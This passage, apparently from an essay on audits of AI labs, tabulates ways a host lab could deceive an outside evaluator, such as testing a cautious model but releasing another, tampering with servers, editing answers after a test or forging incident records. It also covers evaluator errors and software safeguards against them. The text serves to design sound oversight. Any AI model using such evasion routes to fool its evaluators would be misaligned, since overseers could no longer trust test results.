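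| Tests a cautious model and releases another | The comparison with the public service | The difference is small, or only employees use the real model |
| Sends prompts to a different model | The isolated server and the repeat run | It tampers with both servers |
| Edits answers after the test | The hashes held by the third party | It changes them before they reach the log |
| Alters 1 per cent of the incident records | The sample of 300 | She is unlucky, or the forgeries are good |
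| Leaves incidents off the list | The alerts and the computing bills | The incident caused no alert and used little computing |

A host that wants to deceive the evaluator does best by making its dishonest choices before it deposits anything, and by keeping them small. A year-long deception that began before the evaluator signed her contract could survive every check during the visit. Ruling that out would require the continuous monitoring required at the two highest AI Assurance Levels, and Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible in January 2026. But the host would have to keep the alerts, the bills and the public model consistent with its story, and an employee who knew about the deception could reveal it at any time.

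A careless evaluator could undo much of this on her own. She might compare the model's hash with one in the lab's welcome pack instead of the deposited one, and a match there would not verify the model. If she reads only 50 of the 300 records, her chance of catching the alterations drops from 95 to about 40 per cent. She might also accept the first explanation for the missing GPU-hours, or leave her decrypted questions on a lab laptop.

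Software can prevent some of these mistakes by keeping her questions encrypted until the server's hash matches the deposited one, choosing the sample for her, and recording, hidden from the lab, which files she opened and for how long. A colleague can later use the saved hashes and signatures to repeat the technical checks. To reassess her judgement that an explanation was convincing, he also needs her written record of what the lab told her and how she checked it.
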